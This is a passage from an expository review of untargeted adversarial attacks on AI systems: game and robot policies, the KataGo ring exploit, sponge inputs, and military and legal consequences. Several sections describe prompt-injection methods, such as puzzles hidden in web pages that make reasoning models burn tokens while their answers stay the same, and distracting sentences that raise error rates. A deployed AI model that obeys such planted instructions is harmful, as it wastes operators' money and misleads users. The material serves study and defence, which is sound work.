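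In a typical self-driving car or robot, a detector finds and labels objects in each camera frame. A tracker then links these detections over time and estimates how fast each object is moving. A planner predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. Each later stage can absorb an error from the one before it or make the error worse.

Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, and the tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row. An attack that hides a pedestrian for four frames has no effect on the plan, because the tracker fills the gap with its own prediction. A fifth missed frame makes the error dangerous, because the tracker then drops the pedestrian. If it needs three new detections to start tracking the pedestrian again, the plan leaves the pedestrian out for 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 6 metres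 in that time.

A false position can be as harmful as a missed object. If a detector places a parked van two metres to the left of where it placed it a tenth of a second earlier, the van seems to be moving sideways at 20 metres a second. Trackers smooth their estimates to limit such jumps, but even an apparent speed of 5 metres a second could make the planner brake or swerve to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

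If the detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car will probably still avoid them, but if it labels them as a post, the car may plan its path as if they will stay still. The car's response then changes the camera's view, and a slight turn may make the attack fail or work better. An attacker who has chosen the exact label may therefore still not know what the car will do.

Tests based on known tricks can miss these effects. A tester might check whether stickers can turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, and then train the detector to resist them. But an untargeted attacker doesn't need that particular error. If a detector has 1,000 labels, one object can receive about $10^{15}$ different sequences of wrong labels over five frames, and nobody can test them all. Tests that report only robust accuracy also count every wrong label equally, whether it would make the car crash or have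 no effect.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that designers of self-driving cars must build control systems that handle detection errors safely, since signs fall over or go missing even without an attacker. Such systems also protect against many attacks, whatever their method. But a system designed for accidental errors may rely on their being rare and scattered. If a detector misses an object in 1 percent of frames, and the misses are independent, it has a one in 10 billion chance of missing the object in five particular frames in a row. The true chance is higher because consecutive frames look alike and real misses tend to cluster, but an attacker can try to cause all five misses on purpose.

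Engineers can test for this without knowing which attack would cause the errors. They can feed false labels, false positions and long runs of missed detections directly into the tracker and planner and see what the vehicle does.

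## What happens to systems that are merely confused?

An attacker can ruin a system's performance without choosing any of its actions. Attacks designed only to cause the final harm have made game-playing programs and simulated robots lose, and have made language models waste large amounts of computation. Random disturbances usually did much less damage in the studies that tried them. Stronger systems are often harder to disrupt, but several of these failures have persisted in them. The best-known attack, in Go, turned out to be a repeatable trick.

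### Altered game screens

The first tests used neural networks that played Atari video games. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such a network, called a policy, receives the latest screen images and scores each possible action, much as a classifier scores labels.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four games with the fast gradient sign method. They assumed the policy's preferred action was the right one, because game screens have no correct labels, and altered each screen to make that action less likely, without choosing which action would replace it. A wrong move also changes the screens that follow, so one error can lead to more.

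The researchers tested policies from three training methods and averaged each policy's scores over ten games. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and perturbations limited to 0.001, the attack often cut the score by half or more. Perturbations made using a separately trained policy did less damage but still lowered scores considerably in most of the games, even when the two policies were trained with different methods.

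A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in a standard image file. If the system saved the altered screen in that format, rounding would erase the perturbation. The attacker would therefore have to change the numbers inside the system after it had captured the image. A second version of the attack avoids this problem by making large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, a simple tennis game, it drew a false ball below the real one. This version did the most damage for the same total change.

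*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared the gradient attack with random noise on Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the policy's score, and the damage became severe only when the maximum reached 0.05. The gradient attack succeeded at 0.001, a fiftieth of that maximum.

Timing mattered too. Altering every tenth screen did little harm. Kos and Song then used the policy's own estimate of its future reward to attack only when the policy was close to winning a point. This took about 120 altered screens per game, roughly as many as before, but did far more damage. An attacker may therefore need to interfere only briefly, at the right moments, to disrupt a system.

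Retraining on altered screens made the policy resistant to the fast gradient sign method, even when the alterations were larger than those it had trained on. Kos and Song did not try stronger attacks on the retrained policy, and many image classifiers that passed similar tests later failed.

### An opponent that falls over

Attackers can rarely edit what another machine's sensors record, but they can often control something the sensors observe. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this in games between simulated robots. In one game, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails. The policy controlling the runner receives the blocker's joint positions as part of its input.

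The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which policies train against current or earlier versions of one another. Gleave and colleagues froze it and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. They rewarded the blocker only for winning and did not specify how it should win.

The new blocker learned to fall to the ground and lie in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The blocker never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of its games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker.

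To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's joint positions with fixed, typical values. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner receives the blocker's real position | Runner receives a fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The real information helped the runner against a normal blocker, but the runner did far better without it against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly ever by getting in its way.

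Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the other player in that task. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 percent of games, so some policies in that game were fragile against almost any unfamiliar opponent.

The attack was weaker in a sumo game, where a humanoid that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, which was worse than the best normal opponents. It did much worse when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues point out that the adversary then controlled 15 of the other robot's inputs instead of 24. That fits the arguments about high dimensions, although a four-legged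 robot may also be harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first. But the new blocker won by lying where the runner would trip over it, so retraining may have removed the original weakness and left a more ordinary one.

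*When Actions Disappear* (2026) made a similar comparison with chance in card games. The attacker removed some of the legal actions available to programs that had learned by self-play. In a small poker game with 50 states, choosing which actions to remove gave the attacker a 2.2-fold advantage over removing them at random. In a version with 5,531 states, the advantage was 4.8-fold. Further training did not restore the programs' performance.

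### The Go program KataGo

The simulated robots played worse than people would, so poor training could have explained their failures. KataGo is a much harder target. It is the strongest freely available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and KataGo plays better with more visits.

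Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give its network any position and read the output, but did not use its parameters. When an adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Their first adversary exploited a detail of the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

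They repeated the attack against this protected version and got a different adversary. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million, where each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

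The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Training it took 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, which is a substantial amount, but the attack did not require building a better Go program.

### Is the Go attack a controlled trick?

The researchers trained the adversary only to win against KataGo, a Go program, and it found the ring strategy by itself. Once they understood the strategy, they could mostly predict KataGo's mistake. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

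The attack also works on more programs when humans play it. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human experts using the same idea have consistently beaten several such programs. A person who understands the weakness can adapt to each opponent's moves, while the adversary chooses its moves as if every opponent would reply as KataGo does.

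The attacker steers KataGo towards a known mistake with a known result, though without dictating its individual moves. The Go case is therefore weak evidence about attacks with unpredictable effects. It is better evidence that an attacker who starts by looking for any failure can end up with a method that works on demand. It also shows that excellent average performance can hide a gross error that a beginner could learn to avoid.

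### Three defences for Go

Go seems like an easy place to build a robust system because an attacker can only make legal moves, the programs already play far better than people, and the main weakness is known. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022. Some of the program's training games, 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether convolution's focus on small areas had caused the weakness.

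New adversaries beat all three. The table shows the results against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, continued from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
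| After nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training on ring positions had not prepared KataGo for this new kind of attack. The other attacks all used rings, which differed in shape and size in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defended networks had learned to handle the rings they had seen without learning the general idea.

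The defences did make attacks harder, and the original adversary no longer beat the retrained KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, the group's summary for general readers, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5 percent as much computation as the nine-round defender, but its win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

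The vision transformer lost 2.5 percent of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its errors.

Defending against a fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Faster ways to find varied attacks would therefore help defenders, but they would also help attackers.

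### Inputs that waste computation

Some attacks make a system slow or expensive to run, whether or not its answer is wrong. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that two inputs of the same length can take very different amounts of time and energy to process.

Language models break text into pieces called tokens. Common words are often a single token, while unfamiliar strings split into many. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and becomes 4 tokens. One typing error can raise that to 7, and a 16-character string of letters separated by slashes becomes 16 tokens. A translation model also produces its output one token at a time, and each step takes account of the input. The work therefore grows roughly as

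$$\text{work} \;\propto\; n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens. If a strange input has four times as many tokens as an ordinary one and also makes the output four times as long, the work rises sixteenfold.

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the worst inputs. The algorithm starts with a pool of random texts, measures how much work each one causes, combines and alters the best tenth, and repeats. They compared the results with random strings and ordinary text of the same length. The table shows energy use on a graphics processor as a multiple of the energy used for ordinary text.

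| Task | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 1.4 | 30.8 |

Random text caused a large part of the slowdown in the first three tasks but little of it in the last two, where the search found inputs that slowed the systems far more. Random text can therefore slow some language systems considerably, whereas random noise as large as an adversarial perturbation rarely fools an image classifier.

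The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service without knowing its design, by measuring only its response time. Inputs of 50 characters raised that time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. Sponge examples made on one translation model and sent untested to others roughly doubled or tripled the time and energy those models used. As with attacks that cause wrong labels, the attack was much weaker when the attacker had not tested inputs on the target.

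Image models were less affected, because a picture of a given size needs nearly the same calculations whatever it shows. But some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can choose images that produce fewer zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simple, nearly uniform images were about as effective as carefully optimised ones and took a fraction of the computing time to make. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extended the attack to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

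Shumailov and colleagues recommend limiting the time or energy that a model may spend on one input. This restricts how much an attacker's input can consume, but the system may then have to give up on unusual inputs from honest users.

### Slowing down reasoning models

Newer language models give attackers more to exploit. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the operator pays for every token, including those the user never sees. The length of the reasoning varies with the problem, so an attacker can try to make it as long as possible.

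Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid puzzles in web pages and documents that a model might read while answering someone's question. If $q$ is the question, $z$ the altered document and $R(q,z)$ the number of reasoning tokens, the attacker wants

$$\max_{z} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(q, z)\right] \quad \text{while the answer to } q \text{ stays the same}$$

The unchanged answer makes the attack hard for the user to notice.

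A Sudoku took three reasoning models about 21,100 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which are hard for people, took about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues think that puzzles with many small steps are best for increasing token use because the model can check each step, find a mistake and go back.

Most tests used documents containing puzzles about choosing the best actions in a sequence of uncertain events. The document also had to give the model a reason to solve the puzzle without mentioning it in the answer. One document asked for the word "true" somewhere in the answer if the result was above 7, and "false" otherwise. When one user asked when the first human landed on Mars, the model normally used 384 reasoning tokens to reply that nobody had. With the puzzle in the document, it used 10,624 and gave the same reply.

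On a set of factual questions, the attack raised the average length of o1's reasoning from about 920 tokens to 13,500, and every answer was still correct. On GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, the strongest version increased reasoning by up to 27.7 times. Puzzles in instruction files and program code also made coding agents reason for longer, though the paper gives two conflicting figures for the largest increase, 12.7-fold and 17-fold. Pictures with distracting details had less effect, increasing reasoning at most 2.7-fold.

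Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 10,000 wasted tokens add $2.70 to the cost of a question. They also report that newer generations of models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, so better models have not solved the problem.

This attack is fairly controlled because the model follows the hidden instructions, although the attacker can't tell exactly how long it will take. Random text seems to work less well. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studied robots run by models that read both images and text, and found that arbitrary writing in the robot's surroundings did not reliably cause long reasoning. The most effective messages combined a calculation, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a demand for a particular format. Gibberish could slow the translation models of 2020 because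 it split into many tokens, but slowing a reasoning model requires text that seems to need thought.

### Irrelevant sentences and wrong answers

A distracting sentence can also lower accuracy. In CatAttack, which Rajeev and colleagues published in 2025, the attacker adds a fixed, irrelevant remark to a mathematics problem, such as that cats sleep most of their lives. A person would ignore the remark, but according to Kumar and colleagues, it more than triples the odds that a reasoning model will answer wrongly.

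The effect depends on how often the model errs without the remark. If it normally gets 2 percent of problems wrong, tripling the odds of an error raises that to about 6 percent. If it normally gets 20 percent wrong, the error rate rises to about 43 percent. The attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives, but can use the same remark on many problems.

Kumar and colleagues also tried the attack on o1 with factual questions instead of mathematics. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent, and the answers often strayed from the question. The remark added much less reasoning than a hidden puzzle did. Attackers may therefore need different distractions depending on whether they want to cause errors or delay.

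### Agents that loop or act pointlessly

Language-model agents can get stuck even when nobody attacks them. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes two examples from earlier research. When a question lacks an essential fact, reasoning models tend to repeat the same reasoning instead of declining to answer. In software tasks, some agents keep predicting what a program would do instead of running it. They may then do nothing useful, take unwise actions or give up too soon.

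*Breaking Agents* (2024) studied attacks meant to make an agent malfunction. An agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. An attack that makes it repeat a step or take pointless actions can stop it from finishing its task, even if the attacker has no particular harmful action in mind. Errors also do more damage than in a chatbot that answers once, because each wasted step may use paid computation and add misleading text that the agent reads at the next step.

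A test from October 2026 produced such a breakdown in a robot. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents repeatedly revised attacks and defences for a humanoid robot that had to reach a goal. The robot reached it in all 8 runs without an attack or a defence, and in all 8 with only the defence. When the agents attacked the undefended robot, they disrupted 30 of 40 runs. Some attacks made it fall, and others gradually falsified its position so that it left its route.

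The defence helped in some cases, but the robot reached the goal in only 25 of the 120 runs with both an attack and a defence. Thirty of those 120 runs used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, yet the defended robot missed the goal in 16 of them. The later attacks targeted the defences themselves, so a defence that was harmless on its own could give the attacker a new way to disrupt the robot.

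The experiment tested more than confusion in a learned model, because the attackers could falsify sensor readings and in some cases sent commands directly to the robot's motors. Conventional security measures might stop someone from gaining that much access.

In late November 2026, the Danish security company Baldur showed that a simple decoy could waste the effort of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that criminals have used to break into companies and governments. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Baldur created a web address that seemed to belong to its own network but pointed to 127.0.0.1, the standard address a computer uses to refer to itself. ARTEX found the address, began building tools to scan it and so attacked the machine it was running on.

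The decoy stalled the attack and used up tokens the attacker had to pay for. Baldur did this without access to the underlying model or a carefully optimised input, and it did not control the steps ARTEX took. ARTEX's developers could probably block this particular decoy by making the tool check where an address leads before scanning it.

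## Why would an armed force want an enemy's system merely to malfunction?

People stop using machines they can't trust, so an armed force that makes an enemy's drones unreliable may cause the enemy to ground them, without having to control how they malfunction. But an armed machine that malfunctions can kill people, and the attacker can't choose whom. Such an attack could therefore escalate a conflict, and lawyers disagree about which side would be responsible for the deaths.

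### What the attacker hopes to gain

Kwik classifies attacks on military AI by their purpose. In a false positive, the system treats something as a target when it isn't one. In a false negative, it overlooks a real target.

| Aim | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system attacks its own side | A weapon mistakes its owner's tanks for the enemy's |
| Civilian false positive | The system attacks civilians | A guard turret fires on villagers carrying patterned bags |
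| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything except the attacker's forces | A swarm of drones shoots at barrels, trees or people while the attacker's column advances |
| False negative | The system overlooks the attacker's forces | A fabric pattern hides soldiers from the system |
| Random drop | The system makes more errors of any kind | A weapon fires into a field, or doesn't fire at all |

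Kwik compares two imaginary attackers. Alpha wants the enemy's weapon to fire on its own side and ignore Alpha's soldiers as they run across a street. Any other result is a failure. Beta uses random drop, so any error is a success, whether the weapon shoots at the sky, hits the machine next to it or stays still.

Alpha has the harder task, since a specific error is harder to cause than an arbitrary one. Kwik suggests that Alpha might need a backdoor. Without a trigger to control the timing, the weapons would start destroying each other early, and the deployer would notice.

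Beta's approach is old. Soldiers use smoke to block the line of sight that a laser-guided bomb needs. The bomb may still hit its target, or it may fall in a field or on a populated area, and the soldiers have little control over where it lands.

### Getting the system withdrawn

Random drop can achieve some of the other aims, but less efficiently. For example, a less accurate weapon will recognise fewer of Beta's soldiers. Kwik thinks the main strength of random drop is that it pushes the deployer to take the system off the battlefield.

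The deployer may have legal as well as military reasons to do so. A commander who knows that a weapon can no longer tell soldiers from civilians can't lawfully go on using it as before. Random drop should therefore work better against a force that obeys the law than against one that doesn't care whom its weapons hit.

A few failures could ground many machines, because systems of the same type often run the same model and an error in one casts doubt on all of them. Beta may also find it easier to check whether its attack worked than an attacker with a more precise aim would, because outsiders can see whether the drones are still flying but usually can't see what label a system gives an object.

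Public anger can have the same effect as a commander's doubts. If a turret shot villagers because of the pattern on their bags, the force that deployed it might have to retire a whole fleet that otherwise worked well. In a counter-insurgency, local people might turn against that force. Kwik points out that a team with technical skill and a printer could hold back a much richer opponent this way.

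Systems that collect intelligence are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks*, a short analysis of the risks to Canada's armed forces, warns that attackers who lack the skill to cause a particular error may try to make a model misclassify a whole class of objects. Analysts could probably find and correct an isolated mistake, but repeated mistakes could destroy their trust in the system.

These arguments are plausible, but they rest on hypothetical cases and on experience with older countermeasures such as smoke.

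### Errors that hit the wrong people

The obvious objection to Beta's plan is that a less accurate weapon may not fire less often. Beta can't control whether the attack makes the weapon fail to detect people, which would make everyone nearby safer, or detect enemies where there are none, which would put them in more danger. When Beta's forces are fighting among their own people, the weapon may hit those people.

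CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a worked legal case from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, describes a similar risk. One state fires a missile at a military target, and the opposing state hacks into the missile's guidance system. The two sides struggle for control, and the missile crashes in a neighbourhood of the defending state.

Random drop therefore makes most sense where there is little for a stray shot to hit, such as at sea or in a desert, or against a system that carries no weapons. In a city, Beta could do more harm to civilians than the working system would have.

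### Two ways to mislead a drone

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes two hypothetical attacks on an armed drone. The drone is tracking a fleet of military vehicles, and people at a remote command post decide whether it should strike.

In the first scenario, a third party gains access to the drone's classification model and subtly alters which categories count as "enemy". The drone identifies civilian buses as military vehicles and reports high confidence. The operators have little time, so they approve the strikes, and the drone hits the buses.

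In the second, the attacker can't get into the model, so they paint military insignia on civilian buses and other markings on the real targets. The drone labels the buses as military and misses the military vehicles. This time the operators realise what has happened, hold their fire and turn off the target-recognition software.

Puscas expects the first attack to cause rapid and dangerous escalation, possibly leading to military action well beyond the original objective. In the second, the operators mainly lose time and trust, since they have to find the real targets another way. In both cases, the possible involvement of a third party could increase mistrust and make the fighting harder to end.

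Neither attack simply makes the drone's performance drop at random, because both attackers want it to confuse buses with military vehicles. The drone makes the same kind of mistake in both scenarios, but in the second a person catches it and the operators switch the software off, which is what Beta wants. An attacker who only wants the enemy to withdraw the system therefore relies on the enemy's operators to notice the error before anyone dies.

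### Can a person catch the error?

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks on weapons need not be destabilising. People can usually see that a turtle is not a rifle, even when an altered image fools a machine. A person who takes part in the system's decisions or supervises them can recognise the attack and correct the system.

The operators in Puscas's first scenario had that chance and missed it. Real operators have made similar mistakes without any attack. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Puscas reports that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, that their displays were confusing, and that they had too little training. Operational training had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile,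 but nobody had fixed the problem or added it to the training protocols.

Danks is more worried about surveillance and intelligence systems, which process far more data than people can check. An AI system might have no power to launch a nuclear weapon but still influence what leaders believe is happening. Requiring the system to explain its conclusions may not solve the problem. Some sensors analyse images themselves and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original picture may no longer exist when someone wants to check it, or there may be no time to look at it.

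Random errors may be easier to notice than errors chosen by the attacker, because some will be absurd. But an analyst who receives only a summary may never see the absurd labels.

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) also calls human control a "fail-safe", but points out that attackers can target the explanations people rely on. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but its explanation now pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator who saw that explanation might distrust a correct answer. An attacker could therefore get a system withdrawn without making it mislabel anything.

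Human supervision is therefore most useful when the supervisor can see the original evidence and has time to examine it. It gives much less protection in a fast battle or a largely automatic warning system.

### Who counts as the attacker?

The law of war generally lets armed forces use countermeasures such as decoys, false signals and other ruses, as long as these don't break a specific rule. If a ruse makes a bomb miss, the side that dropped the bomb normally still counts as the attacker.

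A party that legally counts as an attacker has extra duties. It must check that the target is a military one, take all feasible steps to limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. A party that uses only a countermeasure must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh proportionality.

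A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as any act of violence against an opponent, whether in offence or defence. Placing a sticker isn't violent, but it may have violent effects. CCDCOE reports wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, deals with hackers who interfere with a weapon. Under its Rule 45, a person who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. The commentary on the rule also covers hackers who gain only partial control. It separates three situations:

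1. The hacker knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at a target, or a kind of target, of their choice. The hacker is responsible.
2. The hacker intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. The hacker is responsible.
3. The hacker only foreseeably causes the weapon to strike indiscriminately. The hacker may have broken the duty to take care, but Kwik reads the commentary as leaving the attacker's duties with the deployer.

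Kwik objects to the third rule. Many adversarial patterns are invisible to people, so even a careful deployer may have no chance to stop the harm. If the adversary who made the pattern has no duty to weigh that harm, civilians lose the protection that the rules on attacks are meant to give them. Kwik therefore proposes that the adversary take on an attacker's duties whenever the harm is reasonably foreseeable to them, even if they didn't want it.

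William Boothby, another scholar of the law of war, bases the test on what the defender wants, whereas Kwik bases it on what the defender can foresee. If a defender turns violence away without choosing where it goes, Boothby calls this a "parry" and would leave responsibility with the side that launched the weapon. Beta could then escape an attacker's duties simply by not caring who gets hurt. Kwik's test closes this loophole, but it needs a threshold for "foreseeable", which Kwik acknowledges is hard to set.

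### Beta and the convoy

Kwik gives the example of an automatic weapon that protects convoys from ambush. If an attack lowers the weapon's accuracy in towns, the attacker can expect, but not know, that it will misidentify some civilians as enemies.

Suppose Beta hangs patterned banners along a market street in a town that the deployer controls. Normally, the weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking any one passer-by for an ambusher, and the banners raise this to 1 in 100. If there are 300 people in the street, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

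$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Without the banners it would be about 3 percent. On a country road with two farmers nearby, it would be about 2 percent even with the banners. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an attack can have a foreseeable result even when its details are unpredictable. Beta can be almost sure that the weapon will pick out someone in the market, though Beta can't tell whom.

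Under the Oslo Manual, the answer depends on what Beta wanted, even though the banners and the deaths are the same in either case. If Beta wanted the weapon to fire indiscriminately, Beta is responsible. If Beta foresaw the shooting but wanted only to get the weapon withdrawn, the deployer remains the attacker, although Beta may have broken its duty to take care.

Under Kwik's test, Beta is the attacker in the market either way. It has to weigh the likely deaths against the military advantage and reduce the danger where it can, for instance by taking the banners down on market days. Beta would probably not count as the attacker on the country road, or if it had corrupted the weapon's training data long before, without knowing where or when anyone would use the weapon.

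Beta's plan might also break the law against attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, because it leaves the victims to chance. Beta could reply that the weapon is a lawful target and that any civilian deaths are incidental. The case would then depend on proportionality, and a plan almost certain to endanger shoppers would be hard to defend unless the convoy was very important.

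The answer could change again if Beta's side controlled the town. CCDCOE argues that redirecting a missile towards one's own civilians is not an "attack", because the violence isn't directed against the adversary. On that reading, Beta could avoid the attacker's duties under Kwik's test, but the state may still have violated the civilians' right to life and its duty to protect them.

States also disagree about whether disabling a system is an attack when nothing is physically damaged. For cyber operations, Denmark, Israel and Peru have said that only physical damage counts, while France, Germany and Japan are among those that also count a loss of function. If this broader view extended to banners, Beta might be carrying out an attack even if the road were empty, but its target would be lawful.

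### Attacks that make soldiers look like civilians

Hiding soldiers from a weapon makes the weapon less violent, so Kwik doubts that causing a false negative usually counts as an attack. But it may break the rule against perfidy, which means gaining an advantage by pretending to have legal protection, for instance by misusing the red cross. A pattern could, for example, make a weapon label soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff.

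Kwik tentatively thinks this isn't perfidy if only a machine is involved, because the law is about deceiving people. The case for perfidy would be stronger if a human operator held fire because of the false label. In an untargeted attack, an attacker who wants any label except "soldier" may get "Red Cross" by accident, which makes it harder to prove that they intended to abuse the emblem.

### What the deployer still has to do

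Even if Beta is legally the attacker, the deployer must still test its systems, make them as resistant to attack as it can, monitor them in use and step in when they endanger civilians. Kwik limits this responsibility to attacks the deployer could foresee and identify. CCDCOE similarly argues that feasible precautions may include protecting a missile's control system from hackers, but acknowledges that no explicit state practice supports this yet.

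Once the weapon has fired on shoppers, the deployer has been warned and could hardly justify keeping it in use in towns without finding the cause. The law may therefore require the withdrawal that Beta hoped for, even if Beta acted unlawfully.

The deployer also holds most of the evidence. Beta can take down its banners after the attack, and nobody can observe what Beta intended. Kwik suggests inferring intention from the technique. A backdoor with a precise trigger, for example, is evidence that the attacker chose the result, while a pattern that just lowers accuracy would be much weaker evidence. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for weapons to record each engagement automatically and store the data securely, so that an international body could check whether people were in control. Such records could also help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

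In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that users must be able to predict an autonomous weapon's effects with reasonable certainty, including the risk of malfunction. It calls for new rules banning autonomous weapons that target people or that users can't understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on where, how long and how often each may strike.

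A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, an attack can suddenly make a predictable system unpredictable. Testing a weapon only in ordinary conditions would not be enough. The other limits don't depend on predicting the attack. For example, a weapon that can fire only twice before a person has to reauthorise it can't fire a third time without that approval, even if an attack makes it malfunction.

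The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describes military AI systems as particularly vulnerable where opponents may try to deceive them. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General again called for a binding agreement. On 18 November, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve human control.

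Three days later, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the decision needed consensus among 128 states, and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. An expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

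## Do these attacks work outside the laboratory, and what limits the damage?

Adversarial attacks can work outside the laboratory, but much less reliably than on digital images. Printed patterns lose their effect with distance, and stickers that fool research models failed on three of the four production cars that researchers tested. Russia now paints trucks to confuse Ukrainian drones, though nobody has shown that the paint works. A second sensor or a human check can limit the damage when an attack succeeds, but these protections help less against an attacker who only wants the system to stop.

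### RAND's tests with a drone, radar and sound

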